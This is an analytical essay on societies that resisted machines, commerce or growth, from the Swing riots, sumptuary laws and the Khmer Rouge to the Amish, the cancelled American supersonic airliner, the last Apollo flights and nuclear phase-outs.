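In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) set out to measure the effect of threshing machines on riots. No census of the machines exists, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or lease with its machine, and others listed a manufacturer's customers. They added the machines mentioned in official surveys of agriculture, then matched all of them to records of riots in 9,674 parishes.

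The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one. Each additional machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, after controlling for population density, the share of farm workers, the ratio of men to women, and distance from the first riot.

This correlation could understate or overstate the effect of the machines on riots. Farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. The count of machines is also very incomplete. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had appeared in an advertisement.

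Caprettini and Voth therefore used an instrument, which is a factor that influences the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through it. Theirs was heavy clay soil. In Britain such soil was hard to cultivate for wheat, and wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none, and the average number of riots fell from over 0.4 to under 0.2. (The article calls this second figure a likelihood, but the graph plots a number of riots, and only 14% of parishes had any.)

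The method works only if soil affected unrest through machines and in no other way. Heavy soil was unrelated to riots before 1830, to spending on the poor, to population density and to the share of land under cereals in general. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini 2017), the discussion-paper version of the study, reports that the result would remain statistically significant unless soil's direct effect made up about three-quarters of the measured effect. Machines therefore probably did cause riots, though wheat parishes may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

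The size of the effect is much less certain. Using soil as the instrument gives an estimate of 6.4 to 6.6 more riots per additional machine, about seventeen times the simple estimate. If that held for all of the roughly 600 machines in the data, they would have caused about 3,900 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The discussion paper suggests that the method mainly captures the effect in big wheat-growing parishes, where many people depended on winter threshing and a machine did the most damage. The estimate should not be applied to England as a whole.

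The link between machines and riots varied with local conditions. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from 15 manufacturing centres and found the link only a third as strong in the nearer half, where labourers could more easily leave for a town job. It was markedly stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which many labourers had kept a cow or some sheep. Both results are simple correlations, because the soil method was too weak within the smaller groups, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

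### Did the riots slow the machines?

The study is also cited for the claim that adoption and patenting slowed for decades where the riots had been worst, but the published article does not contain this claim. The abstract of Caprettini and Voth's January 2017 draft does not mention it either. The claim appears in the October 2019 revision of the discussion paper, which still carries its original 2017 date and is often cited with that date. The abstract of their December 2019 draft dropped the slowdown and reported the finding on enclosure instead.

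The discussion paper compares parishes by their distance from the nearest machine-breaking. A parish at the average distance, 32 kilometres, had a third more patenting inventors in the decade after the riots than a parish where rioters had broken a machine. It also adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853, judging by newspaper advertisements. The historian Eric Hobsbawm made a similar claim in 1952, writing that the threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale".

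The result is plausible for farm machinery but weaker than the finding on the causes of the riots. It does not rest on an instrumental variable, and farmers in districts that had recently rioted had good reason not to advertise a machine. The patent data run only to 1843, too short a period to support a claim about "decades". They also exclude parishes within ten kilometres of a manufacturing centre, whose inventors registered three-quarters of the patents. Even if the slowdown was real, it affected the countryside rather than the places where most industrial invention happened.

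### Whose side the state took

Most of these contests turned on whether the state sided with the machine's owners or with its opponents. German city councils and the emperor took the weavers' side, and the ribbon loom stayed illegal in much of Germany for decades. Parliament took the owners' side against the Luddites, and the machines spread. The army put down the Swing riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though only 19 of the condemned were hanged. (Why governments should favour one side or the other is a question for the theory of political losers.)

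Authorities within a state sometimes disagreed about machines. In November 1830 magistrates in Norfolk advised farmers to give up their threshing machines, and the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, soon rebuked magistrates who made such concessions. Rulers also changed their minds when a ban began to lose them trade, as Saxony's did. A ban was therefore hardest to keep where neighbouring states allowed the machine and could sell its products across the border.

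Opponents of new machinery could still delay it locally, even with the government against them. In 1831, during a dispute over prices, a crowd in Coventry burned down a small factory that was testing steam power for weaving ribbons, and the owners gave up the scheme. By 1838 Congleton, Leek and Derby together had 587 steam-powered silk looms. Two years later steam looms were weaving ribbons in Coventry too.

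## When have societies turned against commerce itself?

The guild weavers and the Luddites opposed particular machines, but they sold their work and wanted a better price for it. Other movements have held that trade, profit or luxury corrupts a society, a belief known as anti-commercialism. Ming officials and Tokugawa shoguns distrusted merchants but mostly let them trade within the country. Of the few movements that went much further, the harshest lasted less than four years, and the only one that has grown steadily is voluntary and sells to the commercial economy around it.

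### Laws against luxury

Sumptuary laws limited what people could wear, or what they could spend on weddings and funerals, usually according to rank. Genoa passed the earliest known medieval one in 1157. *The Political Economy of Status Competition* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024) lists 1,181 European laws from 1100 to 1850. Florence alone passed 61, according to *Regulating and Refashioning Dress* (2021). In 1356 the city restricted women's buttons, and in 1378 it fined a ten-year-old girl fourteen lire for wearing a silk gown with tassels in the street. *Fashion and Self Fashioning* (2012) opens with the girl's case.

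Lawmakers usually gave moral or religious reasons, but Desierto and Koyama think the main motive was to protect their rank. In their model, people value fine clothes partly because they set the wearer above others. When merchants and craftsmen can afford silk, the ruling families can either buy something finer or forbid silk to everyone else. A ban is worth having while ordinary people have some money for luxuries but not enough to get round the law. Once they are richer, enforcement costs too much and the rulers go back to outspending them. The number of laws should therefore rise and then fall as incomes grow, which is roughly what happened.

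Plague outbreaks offer a way to test the first half of this. They killed workers and raised the survivors' wages, and after the Black Death of 1347–52 they struck Italian cities at more or less random times. One outbreak in the previous two decades raised a city's expected number of new laws by about 20%. The effect appeared mainly in republics, not in cities under a single ruler. However, the data do not separate strict laws from lax ones or new laws from renewals, so a city with many laws may have been reissuing rules it was failing to enforce.

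Enforcement was often weak. In 1427 Florence could not find citizens willing to sit on its enforcement board. In Genoa, magistrates recorded more than 560 breaches between 1594 and 1598, according to the University of Cambridge (2014). They caught Salvagio de Aste wearing embroidered silk and gold buttons on 15 September 1595, and three days later he was back in the same square in the same outfit. The fine was probably small compared with the price of the clothes. People in Lucca switched to items the law did not cover, such as rows of silver buttons. But a small town could enforce the laws strictly. Officials in Wildberg, in Württemberg, fined 110 of about 1,300 inhabitants in the year 1713–14, mostly over small items or calico.

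The lawmakers were seldom hostile to commerce. In Italian cities many of them were merchants, and according to one fifteenth-century Genoese law, money lay "dead" in clothes and jewels when it could be earning profits in trade. Florence may also have wanted revenue. A law translated in Macmillan's *Sources for Western Society* refers to a fee on decorated clothing and exempts for ten years whatever women already owned.

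England abolished its sumptuary laws in 1604. Most other countries let theirs lapse over the next two centuries as cheap silks and ready-made clothes spread and the guilds that had helped enforce the laws declined.

### Savonarola's Florence

Girolamo Savonarola, a Dominican friar, wanted to eliminate luxury, whereas the sumptuary laws had mostly limited it. After the Medici, the banking family that had dominated Florence, fled in November 1494, he became the most powerful man in the city. He held no office and relied on his sermons and allies in the government.

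Gangs of boys and young men among his followers acted as enforcers, patrolling the streets and shouting abuse at drunks, gamblers and women, according to History Today's *The Original Bonfire of the Vanities*. Supporters spent months collecting cosmetics, dresses, books and works of art. On 7 February 1497 they went door to door for more, then burned everything in the main square, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Fanatical Monk Inspired 15th-Century Italians to Burn Their Clothes*.

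The campaign left the city's banks and cloth trade alone, and Savonarola prophesied that a repentant Florence would become richer than before. But a threat to the city's trade helped to bring him down. Pope Alexander VI, whose court he had denounced as corrupt, excommunicated him in May 1497 and threatened Florence with an interdict, a church penalty that would have forbidden Christians to trade with the city and so, according to UMass Boston, ruined its commerce. In the spring of 1498, after he had dominated Florence for a little over three years, the government turned against him, and it had him hanged and burned on 23 May.

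### Did the English elite turn away from industry?

The most disputed case is England, where no law or preacher was involved. In *English Culture and the Decline of the Industrial Spirit* (1981), the American historian Martin Wiener argued that the landed class tamed the new industrialists by admitting them to its ranks. Manufacturers could buy estates, hold office and send their sons to the old universities and the public schools (which in England are private). There, he argued, the sons learned to prefer government, the professions or a country house to running a factory. Wiener traced Britain's economic troubles in the 1970s to this change in the late nineteenth century. Keith Joseph, a minister in Margaret Thatcher's government, gave every cabinet member a copy of the book.

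Most of Wiener's evidence consists of quotations from writers, politicians and businessmen. An early review in the London Review of Books objected that such quotations reveal little about how firms made decisions. Managers often had sound cost reasons for refusing a new machine, and the review noted that nobody had shown that British coal mines and spinning mills would have gained by mechanising sooner.

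The historian W. D. Rubinstein replied in 1993 that there was no decline to explain. In his view, Britain had always been mainly a commercial and financial economy, so in moving from factories to banking it shifted towards its strengths. He used income-tax returns, taking London and the surrounding counties to represent commerce and finance, and Lancashire and Yorkshire to represent industry. London had nearly half of the country's middle-class income during the Napoleonic Wars. Its share fell in the early Victorian period and had almost recovered by 1914. The share of Lancashire and Yorkshire rose from just under 10% in 1812–13 to just over 22% in 1865–66, then fell to about 19% before the First World War. Rubinstein also found that few businessmen's sons went to public schools, and that most who did followed their fathers' careers.

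Ian Gilmour, a former Conservative minister, reviewed the book in "Napoleon was wrong" in the *London Review of Books*. He largely accepted its point about schools but not its point about finance. London was the country's biggest manufacturing centre, and people who paid tax there may have earned the money elsewhere. By 1861, nearly 44% of British workers were in manufacturing, mining and industry. These are strong objections, so Rubinstein's tax figures prove little.

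Gilmour also argued that industrialists had always bought land, and not only in England. His main example is the cotton pioneer Richard Arkwright buying an estate for £240,000 in 1811. But Arkwright died in 1792, so the buyer must have been his son, and Wiener would have predicted that the second generation would move into land. The comparison with the United States is better, because Vanderbilts and Astors joined or married into the British aristocracy while American industry was overtaking Britain's.

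The historian David Edgerton (1996), in *Myths of decline*, disputed the related belief that British culture was hostile to science and technology. In the mid-1950s about 44% of British graduates were scientists or technologists, against 34% in Germany, 29% in France and 26% in Italy. In the mid-1960s British firms spent 15% as much of their own money on research and development as American firms did, compared with 14% for German firms and 10% for French and Japanese firms. The military also invested heavily. Between the wars the Air Ministry spent more on research than any other British organisation, and in the 1950s research took 15% of the defence budget. Edgerton had already argued in *Liberal Militarism and the British State* (1991) that Britain relied on technology to fight its wars and therefore built a technically expert state.

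These figures are convincing evidence that Britain was not anti-scientific. They are weaker evidence against a narrower version of Wiener's claim, since a country can train engineers and build bombers while its richer families still prefer not to run factories. Edgerton explains the decline more simply, attributing most of it to other countries becoming more like Britain and only a small part to Britain doing worse than it should have.

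Wiener's book still has influential readers. ITIF's *American Culture and the Decline of the Digital Spirit* (2026), from a think tank that promotes technological innovation, relies on it to warn that progress will falter unless American elites wholeheartedly support digital technology. The evidence for Wiener's thesis is too thin to justify that warning. Even if he was right, the English case involved thousands of private career choices, and nobody with the power to decide for the country rejected industry.

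### Gandhi and homespun cloth

Mohandas Gandhi asked all of India to reject industry. He wrote *Hind Swaraj* ("Indian Home Rule") in 1909, on a ship from London to South Africa, where he was campaigning for the rights of Indians. The book is a dialogue between a Reader, who wants the British out of India, and an Editor, who speaks for Gandhi and thinks expelling them would achieve little if Indians kept British civilisation. The Editor condemns railways, lawyers and doctors, calls machinery "a great sin" and blames Manchester's mills for ruining Indian handicrafts. The British government in India banned the book in 1910.

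Gandhi thought an economy that keeps multiplying wants can never satisfy them, and that people should live simply and make what they need close to home. He did not propose abolishing private property, but he wanted the rich to treat their wealth as held in trust for the poor. He later softened his view of technology, saying in 1924 that he objected to the craze for machinery, not to machinery itself, and making an exception for the sewing machine.

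Indians began boycotting British goods in 1905, when nationalists protested against the partition of Bengal. Gandhi later added hand spinning to the campaign. His ashram, or religious community, made its first homespun cloth, called khadi, in 1917–18, and the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, adopted khadi a few years later. Supporters burned foreign cloth in public and picketed the shops that sold it. For some months in 1925, Congress members had to pay their subscription in yarn, 2,000 yards a month, which they could spin themselves or get someone else to spin. Nobody had the legal power to make Indians wear khadi, so the campaign relied on example and social pressure.

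The value of imported cloth fell by almost half between 1921 and 1922, although world trade was also in a slump. Khadi often cost more than machine-made cloth, so many poor people could not afford it. The boycott also benefited Indian mill owners, although its leader disapproved of mills. The poet Rabindranath Tagore complained in 1925 that spinning was mindless work and could not regenerate the country.

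Independent India mostly chose industry. Jawaharlal Nehru, its first prime minister, had told Gandhi in 1945 that *Hind Swaraj* seemed to him "completely unreal". His government built dams and steelworks, and its second five-year plan, begun in 1956, gave priority to heavy industry. But the constitution includes a directive to promote cottage industries, and a national commission has supported khadi since 1957. The government also limited the number of looms in the big mills to protect hand weavers, though small workshops with powered looms captured much of the market. Official rules required the national flag to be made of hand-spun, hand-woven cloth until the end of 2021, but now allow machine-made polyester.

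### The Khmer Rouge's abolition of money

The Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists led by Pol Pot, abolished commerce. They captured Phnom Penh, the capital, on 17 April 1975 and within days drove its roughly two million people into the countryside. They closed the markets and ended private property and wages. They had printed banknotes but decided not to issue them, so the country had no money. Cambodians worked in cooperatives for food rations. The regime called the people it had moved out of the cities "new people", and fed and treated them worse than the villagers. Some people secretly bartered gold or clothes for rice, at the risk of their lives.

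The Khmer Rouge sought economic growth in Cambodia, even though they emptied the cities and praised peasant life. Their 1976 four-year plan called for three tonnes of rice per hectare, about three times the pre-war yield. They meant to export rice to pay for machinery and then industrialise. Local officials who could not reach the targets often delivered the required rice anyway, taking it from people who needed it to live.

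Estimates of the death toll range from 1.2 million to 2.2 million, in a country of nearly eight million. People died from execution, starvation, disease and overwork. Abolishing money probably made the hunger worse, because people in a starving district could not legally buy food from elsewhere. It did not cause all of the deaths, since the regime also murdered former officials, educated people and ethnic minorities, and purged its own ranks. Vietnamese forces took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979, after three years and nearly nine months of Khmer Rouge rule. The new government brought back money in 1980.

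### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group that came to North America from Europe, are the best-known people to limit technology by agreement. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their population at 421,200, 32% more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church. The profile gives a doubling time of about 20 years, but growth since 2017 implies about 22. Growth in the past year alone implies about 28, though a single year's estimate may be unreliable.

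According to Peaceful Societies, many Amish used much the same technology as their neighbours until about a century ago, and began to examine new devices closely when cars and then electricity spread. They did not stop adopting new technology at some past date, as people often imagine.

The church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, makes the decisions. Twice a year, before communion, its members review the Ordnung, a mostly unwritten code of conduct, and every baptised man and woman has a vote. The bishop cannot decide for them but can delay a question or ignore a gradual change. Nolt (2015), in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, explains that most of the deliberation happens informally between these reviews. Some members try a device, and others talk it over and look at what neighbouring districts are doing. Those who want the change have to justify it, and after months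 or years the district either tolerates the device or tells members to give it up.

The Amish judge a device mainly by what it does to the community, and they worry most about anything that lets people manage without one another. They expect that free use of cars would scatter families, though they do not think a car is wrong in itself. Grid electricity makes it easy to plug in anything in any room, so they prefer to decide first which devices are worthwhile and then power those with batteries or gas. *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* reports that leaders told the researcher Lindsay Ems that new technology might weaken people's sense of purpose.

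According to Elizabethtown College, Old Order Amish, the main traditional branch, may not own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers. They may often use things they are not allowed to own. For example, an Amish man may hire a driver, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric light. Rules are strictest in schools and homes and looser in workshops and on building sites. They also differ between groups. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York will not speak into a telephone, so they ask neighbours to make calls for them.

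Amish rules on the telephone have changed over time. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed phones in the early 1900s and disconnected them in 1910, after gossip on the lines had caused quarrels. Families later shared booths at the ends of farm lanes, and businesses moved their phones closer to the workshop. Amish builders took up mobile phones in the 1990s because new housing sites had no landlines. Many districts might have accepted mobile phones if they had not gained cameras and internet access. By 2015 some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania had settled on a wireless box that connects an ordinary cordless handset and cannot send texts or open web pages, and members who owned mobile phones gave them up.

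These decisions meet all four conditions for a real choice, and those who make the decisions also bear the consequences. But the Amish have not turned against commerce. Lancaster County alone had 1,600 Amish-owned businesses by 2005, according to *Plain Technology* (Tenner, 2005). Many of them sell to outsiders, and they depend on hired drivers and on telephone networks that other people built. American law also makes exceptions for the Amish. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Nobody knows whether a whole country could live by Amish rules, because no Amish community has ever had to supply its own hospitals or phone lines.

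### Voluntary, elite and coerced restraint

The people who made these rules did not always have to live under them. Europe's ruling families wrote sumptuary laws largely for those below them, who had good reason to look for loopholes. The Khmer Rouge leaders imposed their rules by terror, so few people dared to report that the harvests were failing. Amish voters live under the rules they make, so members of a district point out mistakes and can change a rule within months.

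Restraint can also be more or less voluntary. The Amish choose baptism as young adults, but with eight years of schooling and nearly all their relatives inside the church, they would find it hard to leave. Many districts shun members who leave after baptism. Gandhi's supporters could refuse khadi without any such penalty, and most Indians went on buying mill cloth.

How long a movement lasted is a poor guide to whether people wanted it. The Khmer Rouge might have ruled for years longer if a foreign army had not overthrown it. Voluntary communities often fail, and most rural communes of the 1960s counterculture broke up quickly. The Shakers, a Christian sect that held its property in common, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. They were celibate and depended on converts, while the Amish have large families and most of their children stay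 in the church.

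## Why did rich countries lose enthusiasm for growth around 1970?

No anti-commercial movement has governed a rich industrial democracy. Such countries came closest to doubting growth itself between about 1968 and 1974, when critics attacked it as a goal and legislators refused to fund some of the most ambitious technology of the day. Many people shared these doubts, but none of the countries gave up growth. Their governments acted on the doubts only by cancelling particular projects, mostly because of cost.

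### How growth became an official goal

Growth was still a fairly new policy goal in 1970. On the academic blog Progress in Political Economy, the historian Matthias Schmelzer dates its rise to the late 1940s and early 1950s and attributes it to the war, the rebuilding of Europe and competition with the Soviet bloc. Governments had previously cared more about stability and employment. In 1961 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the club of industrial countries, adopted a growth target, which Schmelzer discusses in *Power, progress, and prosperity* (2016).

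Within a decade the goal was under attack. In March 1968 Robert Kennedy, then running for president, told students in Kansas that gross national product (GNP) counted cigarette advertising and napalm but not the health of children. The counterculture went further. Its mostly young members rejected their parents' careers and consumption, and some moved to communes.

Worry about pollution reached far more people. According to Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, up to a third of Americans thought pollution a serious problem in 1965, and nearly three-quarters did by 1970. Early in 1969 an offshore oil well blew out near Santa Barbara, California, and covered the beaches with crude. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, grew from 55,000 members in 1967 to 200,000 in 1971. (Ronald Inglehart's theory of post-materialism, which explains such changes by the security in which people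 grew up, belongs with the other general explanations.)

### "The Limits to Growth"

The best-known attack on growth came from a computer model. The Club of Rome, a private group of scientists, officials and businessmen, commissioned it from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model, described in *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), linked population, food production, industrial output, pollution and the remaining stock of non-renewable resources.

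Their "standard run" assumed that the world would go on working as it had since 1900. In the model, people have children who have children, and factories make the machines for more factories, so population and industrial output both grow exponentially. As industry uses up the best deposits of resources, extracting the rest takes more and more capital, which leaves less for replacing worn-out machines. Eventually machines wear out faster than they are replaced, and industrial output drops. Food production and health services drop too, because they depend on industrial goods such as fertiliser. Population keeps rising for some years, since many people are still young, and then falls as the death rate climbs. These delays cause the overshoot, because by the time shortages begin to slow growth, there are already more people and machines than the remaining resources can support.

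*The Limits to Growth* found that changing one assumption in its model did not prevent collapse. When the team held population constant after 1975, industrial capital kept growing until resources ran short and industry suddenly collapsed. In a run with doubled resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. The team recommended limiting both population and material production and keeping them in a chosen balance, which they called global equilibrium.

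Popular summaries have often made the forecast more alarming than it was. According to the abstract to German History in Documents and Images' *The Club of Rome on "The Limits to Growth" (1972)*, the conclusion was that the world's resources would run out within half a century. Meadows and colleagues actually wrote that the earth probably could not support current rates of growth much beyond 2100, "if that long".

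Economists objected that the model left out how people respond to scarcity. When a material becomes expensive, buyers use less of it or switch to something else, and firms look for new deposits and better methods. In 1973 William Nordhaus argued that changing a few key assumptions dramatically changed the results of an earlier model by Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer whose work the team had built on. According to the Economics Observatory, Forrester replied that Nordhaus had examined the parts of the model separately, when the results came from their interaction.

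I think the most damaging criticism came from Kelly, who pointed out in 1995 that the model, if started in 1600 or 1800, would show a collapse about a century later. Donella Meadows, one of the book's authors, told him that the model could not simulate the world's transition from the Industrial Revolution to whatever came next. The model is therefore useful for showing what happens if nothing fundamental changes, but much less useful for predicting whether anything will.

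*The Limits to Growth* has fared better in comparisons with real data than it did among economists. Turner found in 2008 that the model fitted 30 years of data. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, compared four scenarios with figures for population, industrial output, food, pollution and other variables. The standard run was no longer among the two closest. One of the closest was the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse from pollution. The other assumed exceptionally rapid technological progress, and in it the cost of the technology eventually causes declines but no collapse. Growth stops fairly early this century in both. But the scenarios differ little before 2020, so the fit up to then cannot show which of them the world is following. In 2023 Nebel and colleagues updated the model and again got overshoot and collapse. The result therefore survives newer data,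 but this does not show that the model's structure is right.

### Congress ends the supersonic airliner

A year before the book appeared, the US Congress had stopped a supersonic airliner project that three presidents had described as progress. Britain and France had agreed in 1962 to build the supersonic Concorde, and President John F. Kennedy responded in June 1963 with a plan for a better American plane, on which the government would spend no more than $750 million. He warned that the project might have to end if engineers could not solve the technical problems, if the plane could not cover its costs, or if the public would not tolerate the sonic boom. The boom is a shock wave that strikes the ground along the whole supersonic part of a flight.

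By 1969 all three had happened, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974). In 1964 the government's aviation agency had exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for months. The share of polled residents who thought they could live with the booms fell from 90% halfway through to 73% by the end. The planned aircraft now weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice the 350,000-pound goal in Kennedy's proposal, and the extra weight made the expected boom louder. President Nixon commissioned two reviews, and the outside experts on one advised him to cancel the project. He went ahead because he wanted the United States to keep its lead in air transport.

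In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding the supersonic transport (SST). The House followed on 18 March 1971, by 215 to 204, after a new procedure put members' votes on the project on public record for the first time. By then, polls showed more than 85% of the public opposed the plane. On 24 March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring funds for two prototypes, which the League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* put at $134 million. The University Daily Kansan's *SST Funds Severed; Nixon Denounces Move* (1971) reported that the government had already spent $864 million. In May the House voted to revive the project, but the Senate rejected it again, by 58 to 37.

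Opponents of the supersonic airliner objected to its cost, its environmental effects and the spending priorities it reflected, often giving more than one reason. More than a dozen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, opposed it because of its cost. Senator William Proxmire complained that Nixon wanted $290 million that year for a few jet-setters and only $204 million for urban mass transit. Environmental objections began with noise and grew to include damage to the ozone layer. In early 1971 one scientist testified that water vapour from 500 such planes could destroy enough ozone to cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Within months, other researchers showed that water vapour had almost no effect on ozone, though nitrogen oxides from the engines remained a concern.

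For *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, Bell (1974) wrote to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress and asked why they had voted as they did on the plane. Consistent opponents mostly cited the environment, often along with cost. Members who had switched from support to opposition mostly cited cost or more urgent needs, and many of them still liked the idea of the plane. Bell concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental case could have won alone. The replies came three years after the event and only from members who chose to answer, but the conclusion fits the close votes. Hardly anyone mentioned the counterculture. Earle Cabell, a Texan who supported the plane, came closest when he blamed young people opposed to government help for anyone but the poor.

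The two cases were also connected, because public dislike of the noise made a doubtful investment worse. Boeing thought it could sell up to 1,200 planes if they could fly supersonically anywhere, but only about 500 if the sonic boom limited them to routes over the sea.

Nixon feared that people would see the vote as "a reversal of America's tradition" of leading in technology, but Congress had only withdrawn a subsidy. Boeing was free to continue with private money, though it was too deep in debt to do so. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* reports that the foreign rivals needed massive subsidies and that their makers built only 20 Concordes and 17 Soviet Tu-144s. So it is doubtful, under the four-part test, that the United States had reason to want the plane. The government's later ban on civil supersonic flight over land is a better example of technological restraint, because some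 passengers would have paid for those flights and the ban protected people on the ground.

### The last Moon landings

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) had planned ten Apollo landings and made six. The decision that mattered most came before any of them. In August 1968 its administrator, James Webb, refused to order parts for more than the 15 Saturn V rockets already under contract, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*. His successor, Thomas Paine, dropped Apollo 20 in January 1970 so that its rocket could launch Skylab, a space station. On 2 September 1970 Paine cancelled two more flights. (Apollo 13 had failed to land in April.)

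Congress set NASA's budget, about $3.27 billion for the 1971 fiscal year, but never voted on cancelling Apollo flights. Thomas Paine, NASA's administrator, decided what to cut. Cancelling two flights in September 1970 saved only about $40 million, after the country had spent some $25 billion on Apollo. According to the NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the chemist Harold Urey called the saving "chicken feed" and 39 scientists protested to Congress. They suspected the money would go to the space shuttle, for which they saw no clear scientific purpose. Paine did say he wanted to preserve resources for later programmes.

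Cost therefore explains the cuts only as part of a change in priorities. In March 1970 the White House announced that it would plan space spending alongside the country's other needs. According to Logsdon's *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration* (2014), Nixon also feared after Apollo 13 that astronauts would die, and in 1971 he tried to cancel Apollo 16 and 17 until his advisers talked him out of it. But he was also fighting to save the supersonic airliner, so the space cuts and the airliner's cancellation were not a single turn against technology.

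Environmental worry affected Apollo only indirectly, because pollution control competed with spaceflight for public money. The public had never been very enthusiastic about Apollo. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) found that throughout the 1960s most Americans thought it was not worth the cost, except in a poll at the time of the first landing in July 1969, when 53% thought it was. By April 1970 the figure was 39%, according to a Harris poll cited by The New Atlantis.

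The cancelled Moon landings meet the four-part test better than the airliner does. The United States had the rockets, scientists badly wanted the flights, officials decided against them, and everyone knew this would mean learning less about the Moon. The refusal was still narrow, because NASA went on to build Skylab and the shuttle.

### Zero growth at the European Commission

Sicco Mansholt came closer than any other politician to proposing that countries abandon growth. He was the Dutch commissioner for agriculture in the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union. After reading a draft of "The Limits to Growth", he wrote a long letter to the Commission's president, Franco Maria Malfatti, on 9 February 1972.

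Mansholt (1972) argued that Europe should stop seeking the highest possible GNP and aim at a measure of wellbeing instead. He wanted a "European central plan" that national plans would have to respect, and he accepted that it would mean a distinct fall in each person's material wellbeing. Public authorities would guarantee everyone the minimum needed to live and offer more chances for education and culture. Goods made by clean, recycling methods would be certified and carry a lower rate of value-added tax, and uncertified imports would face a tariff. Cars would be taxed heavily for their first five years, less for the next five and then not at all, to encourage people to keep them longer.

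Parts of the letter would repel many of today's advocates of degrowth. Mansholt thought population was the key problem and suggested ending assistance for large families. He also hoped that Europe could impose its policy on the rest of the world. He wrote that making any of this acceptable to voters was a matter for the political parties.

In March 1972 Mansholt succeeded Malfatti as president, so for about ten months a man who wanted zero growth led the Commission. Very little came of it. He was an interim president and had himself written that the Commission would probably be unable to submit concrete proposals in its last year. Het Nieuwe Instituut, a Dutch museum, states that he never received a reply to his letter to Malfatti. Even the Club of Rome did not favour zero growth, and its co-founder Alexander King wrote to Malfatti to dispute Mansholt's reading of the MIT report, according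 to Martinez-Alier (2014).

Mansholt had more success in starting an argument. In June 1972 the magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur* held a debate on the MIT report in Paris, where the philosopher André Gorz used the word "décroissance", later translated as degrowth. Mansholt was apparently the only politician who attended, according to The Brussels Times' *The European Green Deal 50 years ago*, and many of his peers, from communists to free-marketeers, disapproved.

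### After the oil shock

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped supplying the United States, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. The American economy fell into a recession that lasted until March 1975, and unemployment rose from under 5% to 9%. Much of Western Europe also stopped growing. But growth had already been slowing for some time. In *Sicco Mansholt e la decrescita*, Martinez-Alier notes that Mansholt wrote his letter during an earlier bout of stagnation and inflation, which Martinez-Alier attributes to strong unions squeezing profits at a time of full employment.

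The recession brought the fall in output that Mansholt had wanted, but without the planning, guaranteed minimum or fair sharing he had proposed. Voters who had just lost their jobs had little reason to care about that difference. Zero growth had appealed mainly to people who took full employment for granted, and once they no longer could, governments of both left and right wanted growth back.

Concern about jobs had already begun to change minds in 1971. The American aerospace industry had shed about half a million workers in four years, and unemployment around Seattle, Boeing's home, had reached 14%. This was not enough to save the supersonic airliner, but Heppenheimer argues that the industry's distress made politicians more willing to help it soon afterwards, which helped the space shuttle win support.

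The oil shock showed how much rich countries depended on one resource, but it was weak evidence for "The Limits to Growth" because producers had cut the supply for political reasons and the wells were not running dry. High prices also led people to save fuel and companies to look for more oil, much as the economists had said they would. It is hard to say how much the shock itself weakened the case for zero growth, which had won over few politicians even in 1972. In any case, governments now put their effort into finding more energy, and several turned to nuclear power, which already had determined opponents.

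## Which modern technologies have been refused, and at what cost?

Nuclear power is the best case for measuring the cost of refusing a technology, because rich countries with similar engineers and needs made opposite choices about it. Austria never opened its only plant, and Italy and Germany closed theirs, while France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Economists estimate that Germany's choice costs billions of euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by dirtier air, and several countries have since changed their minds. Scientists and governments have also held back research on cooling the planet, vaccine trials that infect volunteers, genetic engineering and modified crops.

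### From local protest to national law

Opposition to nuclear power usually began next to a planned plant. In the early 1960s, protesters got one cancelled at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) traces national groups such as Friends of the Earth to local protests of this kind. West Germany's movement grew in the same way. In 1975, thousands of people occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, a village in the south-west, and the utility eventually gave up the project. Activists from such campaigns helped found the Green Party in 1980.

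The anti-nuclear movement usually won majority support only after an accident. A German coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a slow phase-out in 2000, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, her government shut eight reactors that year and set 2022 as the deadline for the rest. The energy shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures until April 2023.

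Italians voted on nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. The anti-nuclear side won 70–80% on each of three technical questions, and by 1990 Italy had shut all four of its plants. A government elected in 2008 called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, though that figure came from politicians who wanted new reactors. In a referendum a few months after the Fukushima disaster, 94% of voters rejected their plan to build them.

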